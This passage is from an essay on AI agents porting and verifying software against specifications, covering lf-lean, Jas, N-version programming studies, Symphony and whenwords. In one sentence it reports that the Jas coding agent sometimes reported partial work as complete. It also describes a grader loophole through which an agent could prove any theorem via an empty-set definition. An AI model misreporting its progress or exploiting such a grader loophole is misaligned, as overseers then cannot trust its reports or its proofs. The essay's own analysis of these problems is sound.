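The names with a prime mark belong to the translation. Rocq's and Lean's Boolean types are defined separately, so the theorem cannot require them to be equal. Instead, two types match if there are functions that convert each into the other and undo one another. Two values match if the conversion turns the first into the second.

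The proof has two cases. If *b* is true, then *b'* is too, so the original returns *x* and the translation returns *x'*, which match by assumption. The false case works the same way with *y* and *y'*. If a translation swapped the two results, it would return *y'* in the first case, and the proof would fail because *x* and *y'* need not match.

An agent receives this theorem and the source, and writes the Lean translation. An existing tool then imports the compiled Lean code into Rocq, so that one theorem can mention both versions. The agent writes its proof in Rocq, and a grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions. If anything fails, the agent tries again.

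The generator is easy to use but hard to design. For example, Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, which makes any two true statements convertible into each other. If convertibility were enough, "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "this compiler is correct" for any correct compiler. The generator therefore also requires the parts of the statements to match.

The grader closes another loophole, which arises when a source file assumes that the real numbers exist without defining them. Otherwise, an agent could define them as an empty set in the translation, derive a contradiction from the remaining assumptions, and use it to prove anything. An auditor has to anticipate such cases, since one mistake in the generator would weaken every specification it produces.

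### The results on the textbook

The agents translated 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%, without help. Six hard statements held up 33 others. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the rest.

The source has about 6,000 lines. Theorem Labs estimates that translating each statement once takes about 25,000 lines of Lean, with 215,000 lines of proof. That is roughly 36 lines of proof for each line of source, but nobody has to read the proofs. The company has published the translations and proofs, so outsiders can check them.

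Theorem Labs compares the 15 hours with an estimated 2.75 person-years for people doing all the work, and reports a speedup of more than 350 times. The 2.75 person-years is based on the productivity of past large verification projects, not on a team that did this task. The 15 hours covers only the six hard statements, and leaves out the work of building the generator and the agent system.

The company acknowledges that a textbook is also easier than most software. The statements were probably in the models' training data, although their equivalence proofs were a new task. Most of the definitions are short, and difficulty rose sharply once a statement added 17 or more lines of its own. The agents also worked on one statement at a time, using translations that had already passed. Theorem Labs reports that no attempt succeeded when a model took on more than nine of a statement's dependencies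 at once.

Rocq and Lean are also unusually similar, and a tool for importing one into the other already existed. To do the same for a port from C to Rust, someone would first have to express both programs in one proof assistant. In his interview, De Moura mentions translating Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and, for a language such as C, defining in Lean what each construct means. Either way, anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the translation or the definition.

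lf-lean amortizes something different from what the opening section described. Each statement has its own specification and needs only one accepted translation, so the company spreads the cost of the generator over 1,276 different statements. If the generator works as well on other Rocq projects, their owners will have no specification to write, but the reported results cover only one book.

### Whether the old program is enough

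lf-lean also supports an objection to writing a separate specification. For a behavior-preserving rewrite, the old program already settles every question that a complete specification of equal length would settle, and it exists. The owner can skip the specification and check each new version against the old one.

In the opening section's illustrative figures, reviewers need 50 hours to read either document and 5 hours to check one implementation against a standard. The totals below, in reviewer hours, use these figures and assume that nobody changes the program's behavior.

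| | Read every version | Write a separate specification | Use the old program as the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and one rewrite | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Original and four ports | 250 | 75 | 70 |

The separate specification adds 5 hours in both rows because someone also has to check the original program against it. It also takes time to write, which the table does not count. If the owners trust the old program after years of use and do not reread it, the last column falls to 5 and 20 hours. In this calculation, amortization still works without a separate specification.

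Amazon's experience is consistent with this, since the old AWS engine exposed errors in the specification that was meant to describe it.

One reply is that two texts of equal length can take very different amounts of time to read. Nayuki's two decompressors show that a programmer may give up clarity for speed. If reviewers could read a clear specification at 400 lines an hour instead of 200, auditing it would take 25 hours, and the separate specification would save 20 hours in both rows. A clear program also makes it easier to state and prove further properties, such as the round trip or the solvency of a contract. But owners who already trust the old program, and so would not read it, gain nothing from a clearer version until they want to prove something about it or change it.

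Using the old program as the standard can also make the new one harder to read. The Lean translation of the textbook is about four times as long as the source. Theorem Labs suspects this is partly because it was easier for the models to write out standard definitions again, and partly because they used longer names and awkward constructions to match the source exactly.

Another objection is that a translation provably equivalent to the old program has the same bugs. To prove lf-lean's theorems, the agents would have to reproduce any error in the textbook's definitions. C also leaves some behavior undefined, such as the result of reading past the end of an array, so a new version has nothing to match in those cases. Somebody has to decide what it should do instead, and that decision is part of the specification.

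Old programs also fix details that nobody needs to preserve. If a new version of zlib had to produce the same compressed bytes as the old one, no one could improve its compression. A reference decompressor and a round-trip theorem leave the choice of compressed bytes open. This matters in practice because several zlib implementations compete. Trifecta Tech's *zlib-rs* describes a Rust version that more than 3,000 projects adopted in 2025. Trifecta Tech's *zlib-rs is faster than C* compares it with two others, zlib-ng and zlib-chromium, in speed and compression. A verified reference decompressor could in principle serve all of them, but zlib-rs, whose developers relied on an outside audit among other things, was in wide use before lean-zip existed.

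Sometimes the new program must keep the old one's accidental details, as when AWS replaced its authorization engine. The right check is then an exact comparison with the old program, because a cleaner specification that omits those details would permit harmful changes.

The old program is least useful as a specification when its behavior has to change, because no existing version does what the owners now want. If they change the old program first and then update the fast versions to match, they are maintaining it as a reference model, and a more readable model would be easier to edit. Otherwise, they change the fast versions directly and have nothing to check the new behavior against. Theorem Labs argues that as programs grow, many new features become transformations of existing ones, so their specifications follow from the old ones. lf-lean did not test this, since every task was a translation.

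Lean contains examples of both kinds of program. De Moura says that Lean's simplifier, which rewrites expressions during proofs, has no clear specification because users keep asking for new options. By contrast, the kernel, which checks proofs, does a fixed job in about 5,000 lines. Lean's developers list four independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, and compare their results to find bugs they would miss with only one. One project aims to prove one of the four correct against a formal definition of Lean's rules.

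## Jas: five AI-written ports of a drawing application from one specification

Jas is a vector illustration program similar to Adobe Illustrator but with far fewer features. Jason Hickey, working alone with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced five versions in seven weeks of evenings in spring 2026. Four use Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth runs in a browser. All five read one specification of about 23,000 lines. lean-zip and lf-lean started from existing programs, but Hickey had no earlier version of Jas to translate, so he and the agent had to write down what the program should do.

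Hickey (2026) estimates in *Jas* that he spent 120 to 160 hours on the project, based on the times of his commits. The program has 27 tools, 14 panels and 22 dialogs, and handles text, layers, undo and PDF export. It lacks plugins, gradient meshes and professional typesetting, and the browser port has fewer features than the others. Hickey thinks a developer without AI would need one to two years for a single port, but he had no such developer for comparison. He also didn't have the agent write a port without the specification, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from sharing one.

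### Programs that run their specification

Hickey first described each feature in English and asked Claude to look for inconsistencies and missing details. After discussing these, he revised the description, and only then did the feature go into the specification. The specification is in YAML, a text format for nested lists and settings. It covers the panels, dialogs, tools, menus, keyboard shortcuts and colors of the interface, along with the data that a document contains. In outline, the entry for one button is:

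```
color swatch named "Black"
    shows       #000000
    on click    make #000000 the active color
```

Each port contains an interpreter, a program that reads the YAML when the application starts and builds the interface from it. For a container in the YAML, the interpreter creates the equivalent element in that port's interface toolkit, such as a `VStack` in Swift or a `div` in the browser. It also handles behavior, such as linking a slider to a number field and determining what happens after a click.

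In Jas, the specification is part of the running program, so whatever the YAML expresses needs no separate implementation. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, wrote their production code separately and then checked it against a specification. If Hickey adds a field to a Jas dialog, he edits the YAML once and the field appears in all five ports. But somebody still has to check the interpreter, which is about 12,500 lines of Python and which the agent had to port to the other languages.

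YAML can't practically describe everything, so each port also has its own native code, which Hickey calls an escape hatch. This code covers custom drawing surfaces, hardware-accelerated graphics, gesture handling, and keeping the YAML's data in sync with the toolkit's.

### The color panel

Hickey's main example is the color panel, where users pick a color with sliders, swatches or a typed code. Its specification has 890 lines: 493 for the panel, 250 for a separate color-picker dialog, and 147 for two components that they use. The amount of native code varies greatly between ports.

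| Port | Native lines for the color panel | Purpose of the native code |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 0 | – |
| Browser | about 0 | – |
| Swift | 59 | keeps the panel's data in step with Swift's toolkit |
| Python | about 123 | draws the color bar |
| Rust | about 1,300 | draws the gradient, the hue bar and the fill-and-stroke control |

The five panels together have about 1,500 lines of native code. If each port had needed its own 890 lines, the total would have been 4,450, so sharing the specification clearly helped. It helped the Rust port least, because the Rust panel code is almost 1.5 times as long as the specification. Hickey explains that the Rust toolkit is designed for a different style of drawing than these controls needed.

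### How much the specification governs

The color panel is a favorable example, as the totals for the whole project show.

| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification | 22,866 |
| Interpreter, in Python | 12,569 |
| Rust port | 95,371 |
| Swift port | 71,883 |
| OCaml port | 69,043 |
| Python port | 59,069 |
| Browser port | 5,239 |

The five ports have about 300,000 lines of their own code, compared with about 35,000 for the specification and interpreter. The color panel has fewer than two lines of native code for each line of YAML, while the whole project has 13.

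Hickey writes that the effort put into the specification "amortizes sub-linearly" across the ports, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of ports. That is true of any one-time effort, so the saving depends on how large the shared part is. If each port had needed 22,866 more lines to express the same behavior without a shared specification, the project would have had about 415,000 lines instead of 336,000, so sharing saved about a fifth. This estimate is crude because native code might need more lines than YAML for the same behavior. Hickey also argues that the YAML contains the design decisions and that much of the native code only connects it to each platform.

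The browser port is the best evidence of what the YAML can do alone, because it has no feature-specific code and gets all its behavior from the specification. However, it is also the incomplete port. The four fuller ports have 59,000 to 95,000 lines each. Hickey doesn't break these lines down by purpose or say whether they include the project's roughly 4,600 automated tests, so the share that determines behavior is unknown. That share is probably substantial, since drawing is the program's main use and Hickey lists drawing surfaces and gestures among the things that need native code. He also did not measure whether the ports produce the same pixels.

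At the 200 lines an hour assumed in earlier sections, reading the native code would take about 1,500 hours, roughly ten times as long as the whole project took. Even the YAML would take 114 hours. Hickey inspected changes directly because the agent sometimes reported partial work as complete, but his confidence in the ports rests largely on testing them and comparing them with each other.

### Gaps that appeared when ports behaved differently

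Those comparisons were a good test of the specification. When two ports read the same YAML and behave differently, either one of them has a bug or the YAML allows both behaviors. OpenAI also used implementations in several languages to expose ambiguities in a specification. Hickey describes five cases from the color panel, three of them particularly clear.

One difference between the ports concerns colors set by hue, saturation and brightness. At zero saturation every hue gives the same gray, so the conversion between color formats does not determine the hue. The Python and Rust ports set it to zero, which is red, so a user who dragged the saturation of a green down to zero and back up got red. The OCaml and Swift ports kept the old hue, so the green came back. Hickey found the difference within the first hour of testing the panel by hand and changed the specification to require that the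 hue keep its value.

The same thing happened with the four printing inks: cyan, magenta, yellow and black. At 100% black, the amounts of the other three make no visible difference. Three of the four native ports reset them to zero, so the user's color was gone when the user lowered the black. Only one port kept them, and Hickey decided it was right.

The third case involves an old set of "web-safe" colors, in which each channel's value must be a multiple of 51. The specification had no rule for when to round. One port rounded while the user dragged the slider, which made the slider jump. Two others rounded only the displayed number and stored the wrong value. The specification now requires ports to round whenever they store a value.

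Hickey found that most gaps appear when a second port is added. A third port exposes fewer, subtler ones, and further ports mostly confirm that earlier corrections have reached every version. He does not count gaps by port, but 32 of the project's 1,807 commit messages explicitly mention a difference between ports.

Simple counting makes his finding plausible. The four native ports split two against two on the hue problem and three to one on the ink problem. Of the six possible pairs of ports, four would have exposed the hue problem and three the ink problem. Of the four possible trios, all would have exposed the hue problem and three the ink problem. A tester therefore has at least an even chance of noticing such a gap with two ports and at least a 75% chance with three. Hickey thinks three or four ports would have given most of the benefit of five.

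This counting applies only to gaps that the ports filled differently. If all four had reset the inks to zero, comparing them would not have revealed the gap.

### Testing five ports by hand

Hickey's automated tests compare the data inside each port, but they miss many problems with appearance and timing, such as the position of a scroll bar or the order in which fields receive keyboard input. He therefore wrote numbered scenarios, went through them by hand in each port, and recorded the date each one passed. The color panel alone has 98 scenarios, so testing it in all five ports requires 490 checks, which would take about eight hours at a minute each. There are 13 other panels.

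Manual testing took the largest share of the remaining developer time, more than writing the specification or implementing the ports. In the saving formula, this is the work of checking each implementation and re-checking it after a change. A person does most of this work, so a fifth drawing program needs as many hours of testing as the fourth did. Even when a behavior change takes one edit in the YAML, someone still has to look at all five programs. Hickey expects testing could come to dominate development time with many more ports or features.

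### N-version programming and shared mistakes

Hickey presents Jas as a revival of N-version programming, a method proposed in the late 1970s to make software more reliable. Several teams independently write the same program from one specification. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a separate program accepts the majority answer.

The method could greatly reduce failures if the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, at least two fail together on a fraction 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is one in a thousand, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

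Writing N versions takes about N times as much work as writing one, which *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calls a major issue. Hickey says that developers largely abandoned N-version programming for this reason. That is true of ordinary software, but *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway signaling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among its uses.

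The other drawback is that programmers make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two universities to write a small missile-defense program from one specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven versions passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran each on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program.

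Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

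Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. But in most of the other experiments Bishop reviewed, omissions and ambiguities in the specification were the main source of shared faults. He also points out that the missile program may be close to a worst case because it combines many conditions with "or". One true condition hides errors in the others, and the errors tend to become visible in several versions at once.

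Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had not tested for independence. They also noted that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion.

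### Whether ports from one AI model share errors

AI agents have made extra versions cheap, but that doesn't make them independent. Two 2026 studies measured how often AI-written programs fail together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with 23 AI models, each writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. The other 21 often failed together. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

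The most common mistake was in the launch conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through its corners is much too large, and the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues trace most errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a different fault, in comparing angles, but the circle mistake looks more like bad geometry.

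Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting easily removed that program's mistakes but did much less to remove mistakes the programs shared, since the groups that failed at all did so on about 415 inputs on average. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

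*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the versions come from the same model. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The paper calculates how much reliability a majority vote would add if failures were independent, and what fraction of that gain the vote achieved. The table gives the results for groups of five versions.

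| Factor | Share of the possible gain if all five versions use the same one | Share if at least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped the most, but even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Failures were also more strongly correlated on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, where the difference between same-model and mixed-model pairs grew. Many of the models were small or old, and contest problems are unlike drawing programs, so the percentages may not apply to current models writing a drawing program. Nogueira and colleagues think larger software would do no better, since contest problems are unusually clear and self-contained.

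Both studies give reason to doubt that the Jas ports are independent. The ports differ in language and toolkit, but two releases of one company's model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, wrote them all. The hue and ink problems also occurred at boundaries, where Nogueira and colleagues found same-model versions most alike. Hickey normally carried a change from the browser port to Rust, then to Swift, OCaml and Python, so the ports were not separate attempts. The agent also kept 57 memory files of preferences and earlier corrections. Hickey acknowledges that the shared specification and training data weaken the case for independence, but thinks the very different toolkits provide some variety that the programs of the 1980s lacked.

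Comparing the ports also requires less independence between them than voting does. A vote fails when the majority is wrong, but a tester who compares ports only needs one to behave differently. In the ink problem, a vote would have chosen the wrong behavior, while the comparison led Hickey to the right one. The hue problem shows that one family of models can answer the same open question in different ways.

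Older experiments support this use of several versions. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. Comparing their versions revealed seven faults. All were omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, not mistakes in design, and five affected only one version. When researchers later repeated the comparison and investigated every disagreement, they found 31 of 33 known faults. In a similar test of the missile programs, they found 18 of 27, counting a fault as found only if the majority was right.

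Hickey could probably have learned more from the comparisons by giving one of the ports to another company's model. Judging by figures from Nogueira and colleagues, that would have helped more than adding another programming language. It would not have helped with an error in the YAML itself, a risk Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". Avoiding that risk takes somebody who knows what the program should do. Hickey has used vector illustration programs since 1990, and he warns that a developer without that experience might gain less from his method.

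## Symphony and whenwords: software published as a specification for agents to implement

Hickey kept all five versions of Jas, so he could correct the specification whenever two of them behaved differently. Some developers now publish only the specification. Each user has a coding agent implement it in a programming language they choose, and the specification's author will probably never see the result. OpenAI released a program called Symphony this way in early 2026, and the developer Drew Breunig did the same with a small library called whenwords.

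### What OpenAI released

Symphony assigns work to coding agents. Engineers at OpenAI had been running several sessions of Codex, the company's agent, at once, and most could manage three to five before they lost track. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026), they built Symphony to ease this problem. It monitors a task board in Linear, an issue tracker, and starts an agent in a separate folder for each open task. It restarts agents that crash, and people review the finished work.

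Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, describe how the specification came about. The first version was a single Codex session that checked Linear at intervals and was not very reliable. The second was part of the team's main code repository. Once other teams at OpenAI were using it, the team extracted the idea into one Markdown file, SPEC.md, and had Codex implement it in Elixir, which has good built-in support for supervising many processes at once. Codex did this in one attempt, and the team kept improving both the file and the code. They also had Codex implement the file in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities and simplify the system. They report that this succeeded in every language, but do not explain what counted as success.

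Section 13.6 ends at line 1,363 of the file, and pseudocode for the main algorithms follows. The file defines the program's data field by field, along with its configuration, error handling and logging. It deliberately leaves open where the logs go, whether there is a dashboard, and how strictly an implementation confines its agents, among other matters. The README of OpenAI's *Symphony* also offers the Elixir code as an experimental alternative to using the specification. It describes the whole project as a preview for trusted environments, but Tessl reported that Brock, one of the three OpenAI engineers, wrote on X that he expects people to develop and share open-source software this way in future.

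### The objection that the specification is code

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to generate a working program cannot be simpler than the program. Her main example is Symphony.

Much of SPEC.md supports her. It lists 14 fields for a single agent session, with their types, much as a database schema would. The start-up procedure is pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a real function with few changes. One section repeats the configuration settings, deliberately, so that an agent can implement them quickly. The rule for retrying a failed task is a formula, in milliseconds:

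```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), maximum)
```

With the default maximum of 300,000 milliseconds, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds each time. An implementer could type this line into most programming languages almost unchanged.

Gonzalez thinks this is unavoidable because an author who needs precision will end up writing code, or structured English that closely resembles it. She cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that mathematics stagnated while people wrote it in words and advanced once they had symbols.

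She also disputes that working from a specification makes people more careful. In her view, writing a good specification should be harder than coding, because the author has to think critically before building anything, and people who adopt specifications to save time will skip that thinking. She believes an AI system wrote much of SPEC.md, and finds that the rules in parts of it have no common purpose.

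Gonzalez then followed the README's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she prompted Claude to fix. After that the program ran without error messages, but when she gave it the sample task of creating a blank git repository, the Codex agent kept running without making progress. OpenAI could add detail to the specification to prevent such failures, but she notes that it is already a sixth as long as the Elixir code. Even a very detailed specification might not be enough. The data format YAML has one, along with a conformance suite, but she says the vast majority of YAML implementations still do not fully conform.

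### One document for six languages

Even if Gonzalez is right that SPEC.md is a kind of code, one copy of it served six languages. At the opening section's illustrative rate of 50 hours to read an implementation, a document a sixth as long would take about 8 hours.

| Reviewer hours | One implementation | Six implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the code | 50 | 300 |
| Read a specification one-sixth as long, then check | 13 | 38 |
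| Read a specification as long as the code, then check | 55 | 80 |

Even if OpenAI had to make the file as long as the Elixir code, six implementations would still take far fewer hours with it than without it. Gonzalez's argument about length holds for a program that someone implements once, and only if the specification has to be nearly as long as the code.

The five hours for checking are harder to defend, because Kotliarskyi and colleagues do not mention any runnable tests that all six versions had to pass. Such tests would be awkward to write, because Symphony depends on Linear, the file system and a running Codex process, and a tester would have to supply or imitate all three. If reviewers have to read each implementation anyway, SPEC.md adds 8 hours and saves none. The lack of shared tests is therefore Symphony's main weakness as an example of amortization.

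Gonzalez does not say what unit the one-sixth figure is based on, or whether the Elixir total includes tests. Cedar's model is about a seventh as long as the Rust code it describes, but it determines the engine's answer to every request. SPEC.md is short partly because it leaves more to the implementer.

The five extra versions are also better counted as work on the specification than as reuse of it. OpenAI made them to find mistakes in the text, as Hickey did with his second and third ports, and has not reported using them for anything else. *OpenAI Symphony Architecture Deep Dive*, by the software vendor Verdent, describes them as validation exercises and estimates that building a production-ready version from the specification takes weeks. Verdent gives no data for the estimate, but it is a useful contrast with Codex's single attempt at the Elixir version.

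### What one failed port shows

Gonzalez's Haskell version disproves the claim that any agent can reliably build Symphony in any language, but it is much weaker evidence of how often agents fail. Even if OpenAI's report of six successes in six attempts is entirely accurate, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a failure on the seventh attempt would not be surprising.

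Her attempt also differed from OpenAI's in at least three ways. She used Claude Code instead of Codex and Haskell instead of one of OpenAI's six languages, and she had not designed the program. OpenAI's engineers knew what Symphony should do and could edit the file when a version went wrong. Gonzalez was in the position of an ordinary user, so her attempt is the more relevant test of the practice, but nobody can tell from one attempt which difference mattered. The file she used may also have differed from OpenAI's, since she published her result on 17 March and OpenAI described its revisions on 27 April without dating them.

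She does not trace the stalled agent to a gap in SPEC.md. When told that a more common language would have worked better, she answers that an agent that struggles with Haskell cannot generalize beyond its training data. If she is right, the fault lies with the agent, and a perfect specification might have failed as well. The YAML example has a similar problem. It shows that implementers deviate from detailed specifications, which is a reason to test each implementation, whatever its specification.

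### A library without code

Breunig's whenwords converts between timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026) describes a specification of about 500 lines for five functions, a file of language-independent tests, and a short prompt that the user pastes into a coding agent. The prompt tells the agent to read the specification, turn the test file into tests in the chosen language, write the functions, and keep going until every test passes.

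*Building whenwords*, the installation guide, lists 125 tests: 36 for relative times, 26 for formatting durations, 33 for parsing them, 21 for dates and 9 for date ranges. Breunig later told a conference there were about 750. Whenwords is easier to check than Symphony because each function turns an input into an output, so a test needs only an input and the expected output.

Breunig tried Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt in every language. He also made an Excel-formula version, which takes more work to install. Willison (2026), in *A Software Library with No Code*, was impressed by how much a coding agent can do with good language-independent tests. Projects with much larger conformance suites have taken this approach further.

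The tests contained a mistake, though. The specification tells the implementer to round up in several situations, so that 90 seconds ago becomes "2 minutes ago". *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (Breunig, 2026) recounts that a reader, Mathias Lafeldt, compared the tests with the written rules and noticed that three tests rounded down instead. Since the prompt requires every test to pass, an agent that obeyed it had to break the written rule. Comparing the seven language versions would not have exposed the mistake, because they would all have passed the same wrong tests.

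### Where Breunig would still publish code

When he released whenwords, Breunig gave five situations in which he would want a library with code:

- **Speed matters.** A browser built from a specification alone would be slow until many users had found its problems and someone had recorded the fixes as code.
- **Testing is complicated.** A line added to help the Elixir version might break the Ruby one, or might help Claude and confuse Codex.
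- **Users need support.** Each customer has different code, so the developer can hardly reproduce a customer's bug.
- **Updates matter.** Software such as the web server nginx needs regular security fixes.
- **A community matters.** Many people using the same code find and fix more bugs.

Testing changes the arithmetic most, because anyone who publishes a specification-only library has to check versions that don't exist yet as well as those already in use. Breunig imagines testing each edit with 4 agents and 20 languages, which would require 80 builds and, at 125 tests per build, produce 10,000 test results. Machines can do most of this work, but for whenwords he thought the publisher might instead make users responsible for whatever their agents produce.

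Two months later, in *The Spec Driven Development Triangle* (Breunig, 2026), the write-up of a conference talk, he says he was wrong to expect code to simply follow from specifications and tests. Writing the code forces decisions that the specification did not settle, and somebody has to add those decisions to it. He now considers libraries without code to be toys because nobody has proven them in use. Private implementations make the problem worse because an agent settles the same open question separately for each user, and the author hears about it only if a user reports it.

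Breunig built a tool called Plumb to keep the specification and the code in sync. When a programmer commits a change, Plumb extracts the decisions from the new code and from the conversation with the agent, and blocks the commit until the programmer has approved or rejected them. It then updates the specification. Breunig has used Plumb mainly to develop Plumb itself and says it is untested on large projects. Plumb interrupts the programmer by design, so maintaining the specification still takes work, in the form of small reviews.

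### Moving a specification from one agent to another

Anyone who publishes a specification for any agent to implement assumes that different agents will build much the same program from it. Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, tested this at the software company EPAM. They asked several coding agents to build a converter that translates Oracle database scripts into scripts for PostgreSQL, another database system. Each agent wrote its own specification, and the researchers then had some of the agents build the converter from a specification that another agent had written. They ran the converters on 1,802 Oracle scripts for which they already had PostgreSQL versions.

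The table gives three of their measures. Text overlap compares the words and symbols of the output with those of the expected script, and structural similarity compares the trees that a parser builds from the two. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Agent that built the converter | Agent that wrote the specification | Text overlap | Valid SQL | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro (Amazon) | Kiro | 0.37 | 34% | 0.21 |
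| Kiro | Gemini | 0.71 | 44% | 0.31 |
| Gemini (Google) | Gemini | 0.73 | 46% | 0.69 |
| Gemini | Kiro, first run | 0.68 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini | Kiro, second run | 0.04 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Copilot | 0.75 | 44% | 0.26 |
| Copilot | Kiro | 0.69 | 43% | 0.55 |
| Copilot | Gemini | 0.67 | 63% | 0.51 |

Gemini failed almost completely in both attempts with Kiro's specification. But Kiro did better with Gemini's specification than with its own, and so did Copilot on two of the three measures. Length did not explain the results, since Kiro's specification had about 1,597 lines and Gemini's only 193.

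These data are limited. Gemini with Kiro's specification is the only transfer that Grynets and colleagues report repeating, and its text overlap fell from 0.68 to 0.04 between the two runs. In a separate set of results, the same three agents produced 15 to 30 percentage points more valid SQL from their own specifications after tuning, a larger change than most transfers produced. Two different combinations in the table have identical scores for valid SQL (43.51%) and for exact matches (13.15%). The converters may have left the same scripts unchanged, or someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row.

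The collapse with Kiro's specification is too large to dismiss, but an owner would easily notice it. A converter that produces almost no valid SQL fails any test immediately, so the owner would lose time on another attempt but probably wouldn't put the bad version into use. Subtler misreadings would be more dangerous, and the study's measures are too coarse to detect them.

Grynets and colleagues also tried adapting the specification. When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's text in its preferred form, Gemini's share of valid SQL rose to 44%. The same step reduced Copilot's share from 43% to 14%. When the agents searched the specification for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, the share of valid SQL was 14% for Gemini and 44% for Copilot. They suggest keeping one common specification and giving each agent its own view of it. That would preserve the audit only if people check the finished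 code against the common text, because an agent that rewrites the text can drop or change a rule that a reviewer approved.

Symphony and whenwords offer little further evidence on this. OpenAI used Codex for all six of its versions, and Breunig describes his successes with Claude. Gonzalez moved a specification from one company's agent to another's, and hers is the version that failed.

### How much reuse there has been

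The two specifications have at least 19 documented implementations between them.

| Specification | Made by | Implementations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| whenwords | Breunig | 7 languages and Excel | examples |
| whenwords | Willison | LOLCODE, Rockstar, WebAssembly Text | demonstration |
| whenwords | a Ruby developer | Ruby | package for other people |
| Symphony | OpenAI | Elixir | reference implementation |
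| Symphony | OpenAI | TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java, Python | finding ambiguities |
| Symphony | Gonzalez | Haskell | test of the claim |

Fourteen of these came from the people who published the specifications. Willison (2026), in *whenwords Esoteric Languages*, chose deliberately odd languages for three of the other five to show how versatile the specification is. Only the Ruby package and the Elixir version look like software for other people to run. There may be many private implementations, since a user can paste in the prompt without telling anyone.

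GitHub stars and forks don't measure how many implementations a specification has produced. Symphony had more than 15,000 stars by 23 April, and whenwords had 985 stars and 61 forks by 30 January, according to Ecosyste.ms' *whenwords* (2026). Starring a repository takes one click, and forking copies it without implementing anything. Some forks reuse the code instead of the specification. For example, one modified copy of *Symphony* adds instructions for using the Elixir version with GitHub's project boards.

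There is even less evidence that implementations follow changes to their specifications. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the whenwords repository from 30 January shows that Breunig last updated it on 20 January, so there had been little to follow. The Ruby package's documentation, reproduced in the Ruby Toolbox's *whenwords*, credits Breunig's specification without naming a revision, so users cannot tell from it whether the package predates the correction to the rounding tests. OpenAI has no plan to maintain Symphony as a standalone product, but its specification may have changed. Verdent's *What Is Symphony Open Source* describes requirements marked MUST, SHOULD and MAY, while the passages that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published in April use ordinary lower-case wording. If the specification did change, anyone who built from the earlier text has to work out which rules have become binding.

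Private implementations also have to be checked separately. If 100 Ruby projects each generate whenwords and spend half an hour running the tests and looking over the code, they spend 50 hours in total. A published package needs that half hour once, plus the time its users take to decide whether to trust it. *Building whenwords* argues that a user who generates the code can audit every line and has no supply chain to worry about. But strangers wrote the specification that the agent follows, so it needs an audit too. Ruby programmers can now install a published package instead, and then only its developer has to run the agent.

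## Test suites as shared specifications: Bun's port to Rust and the HTML parsers

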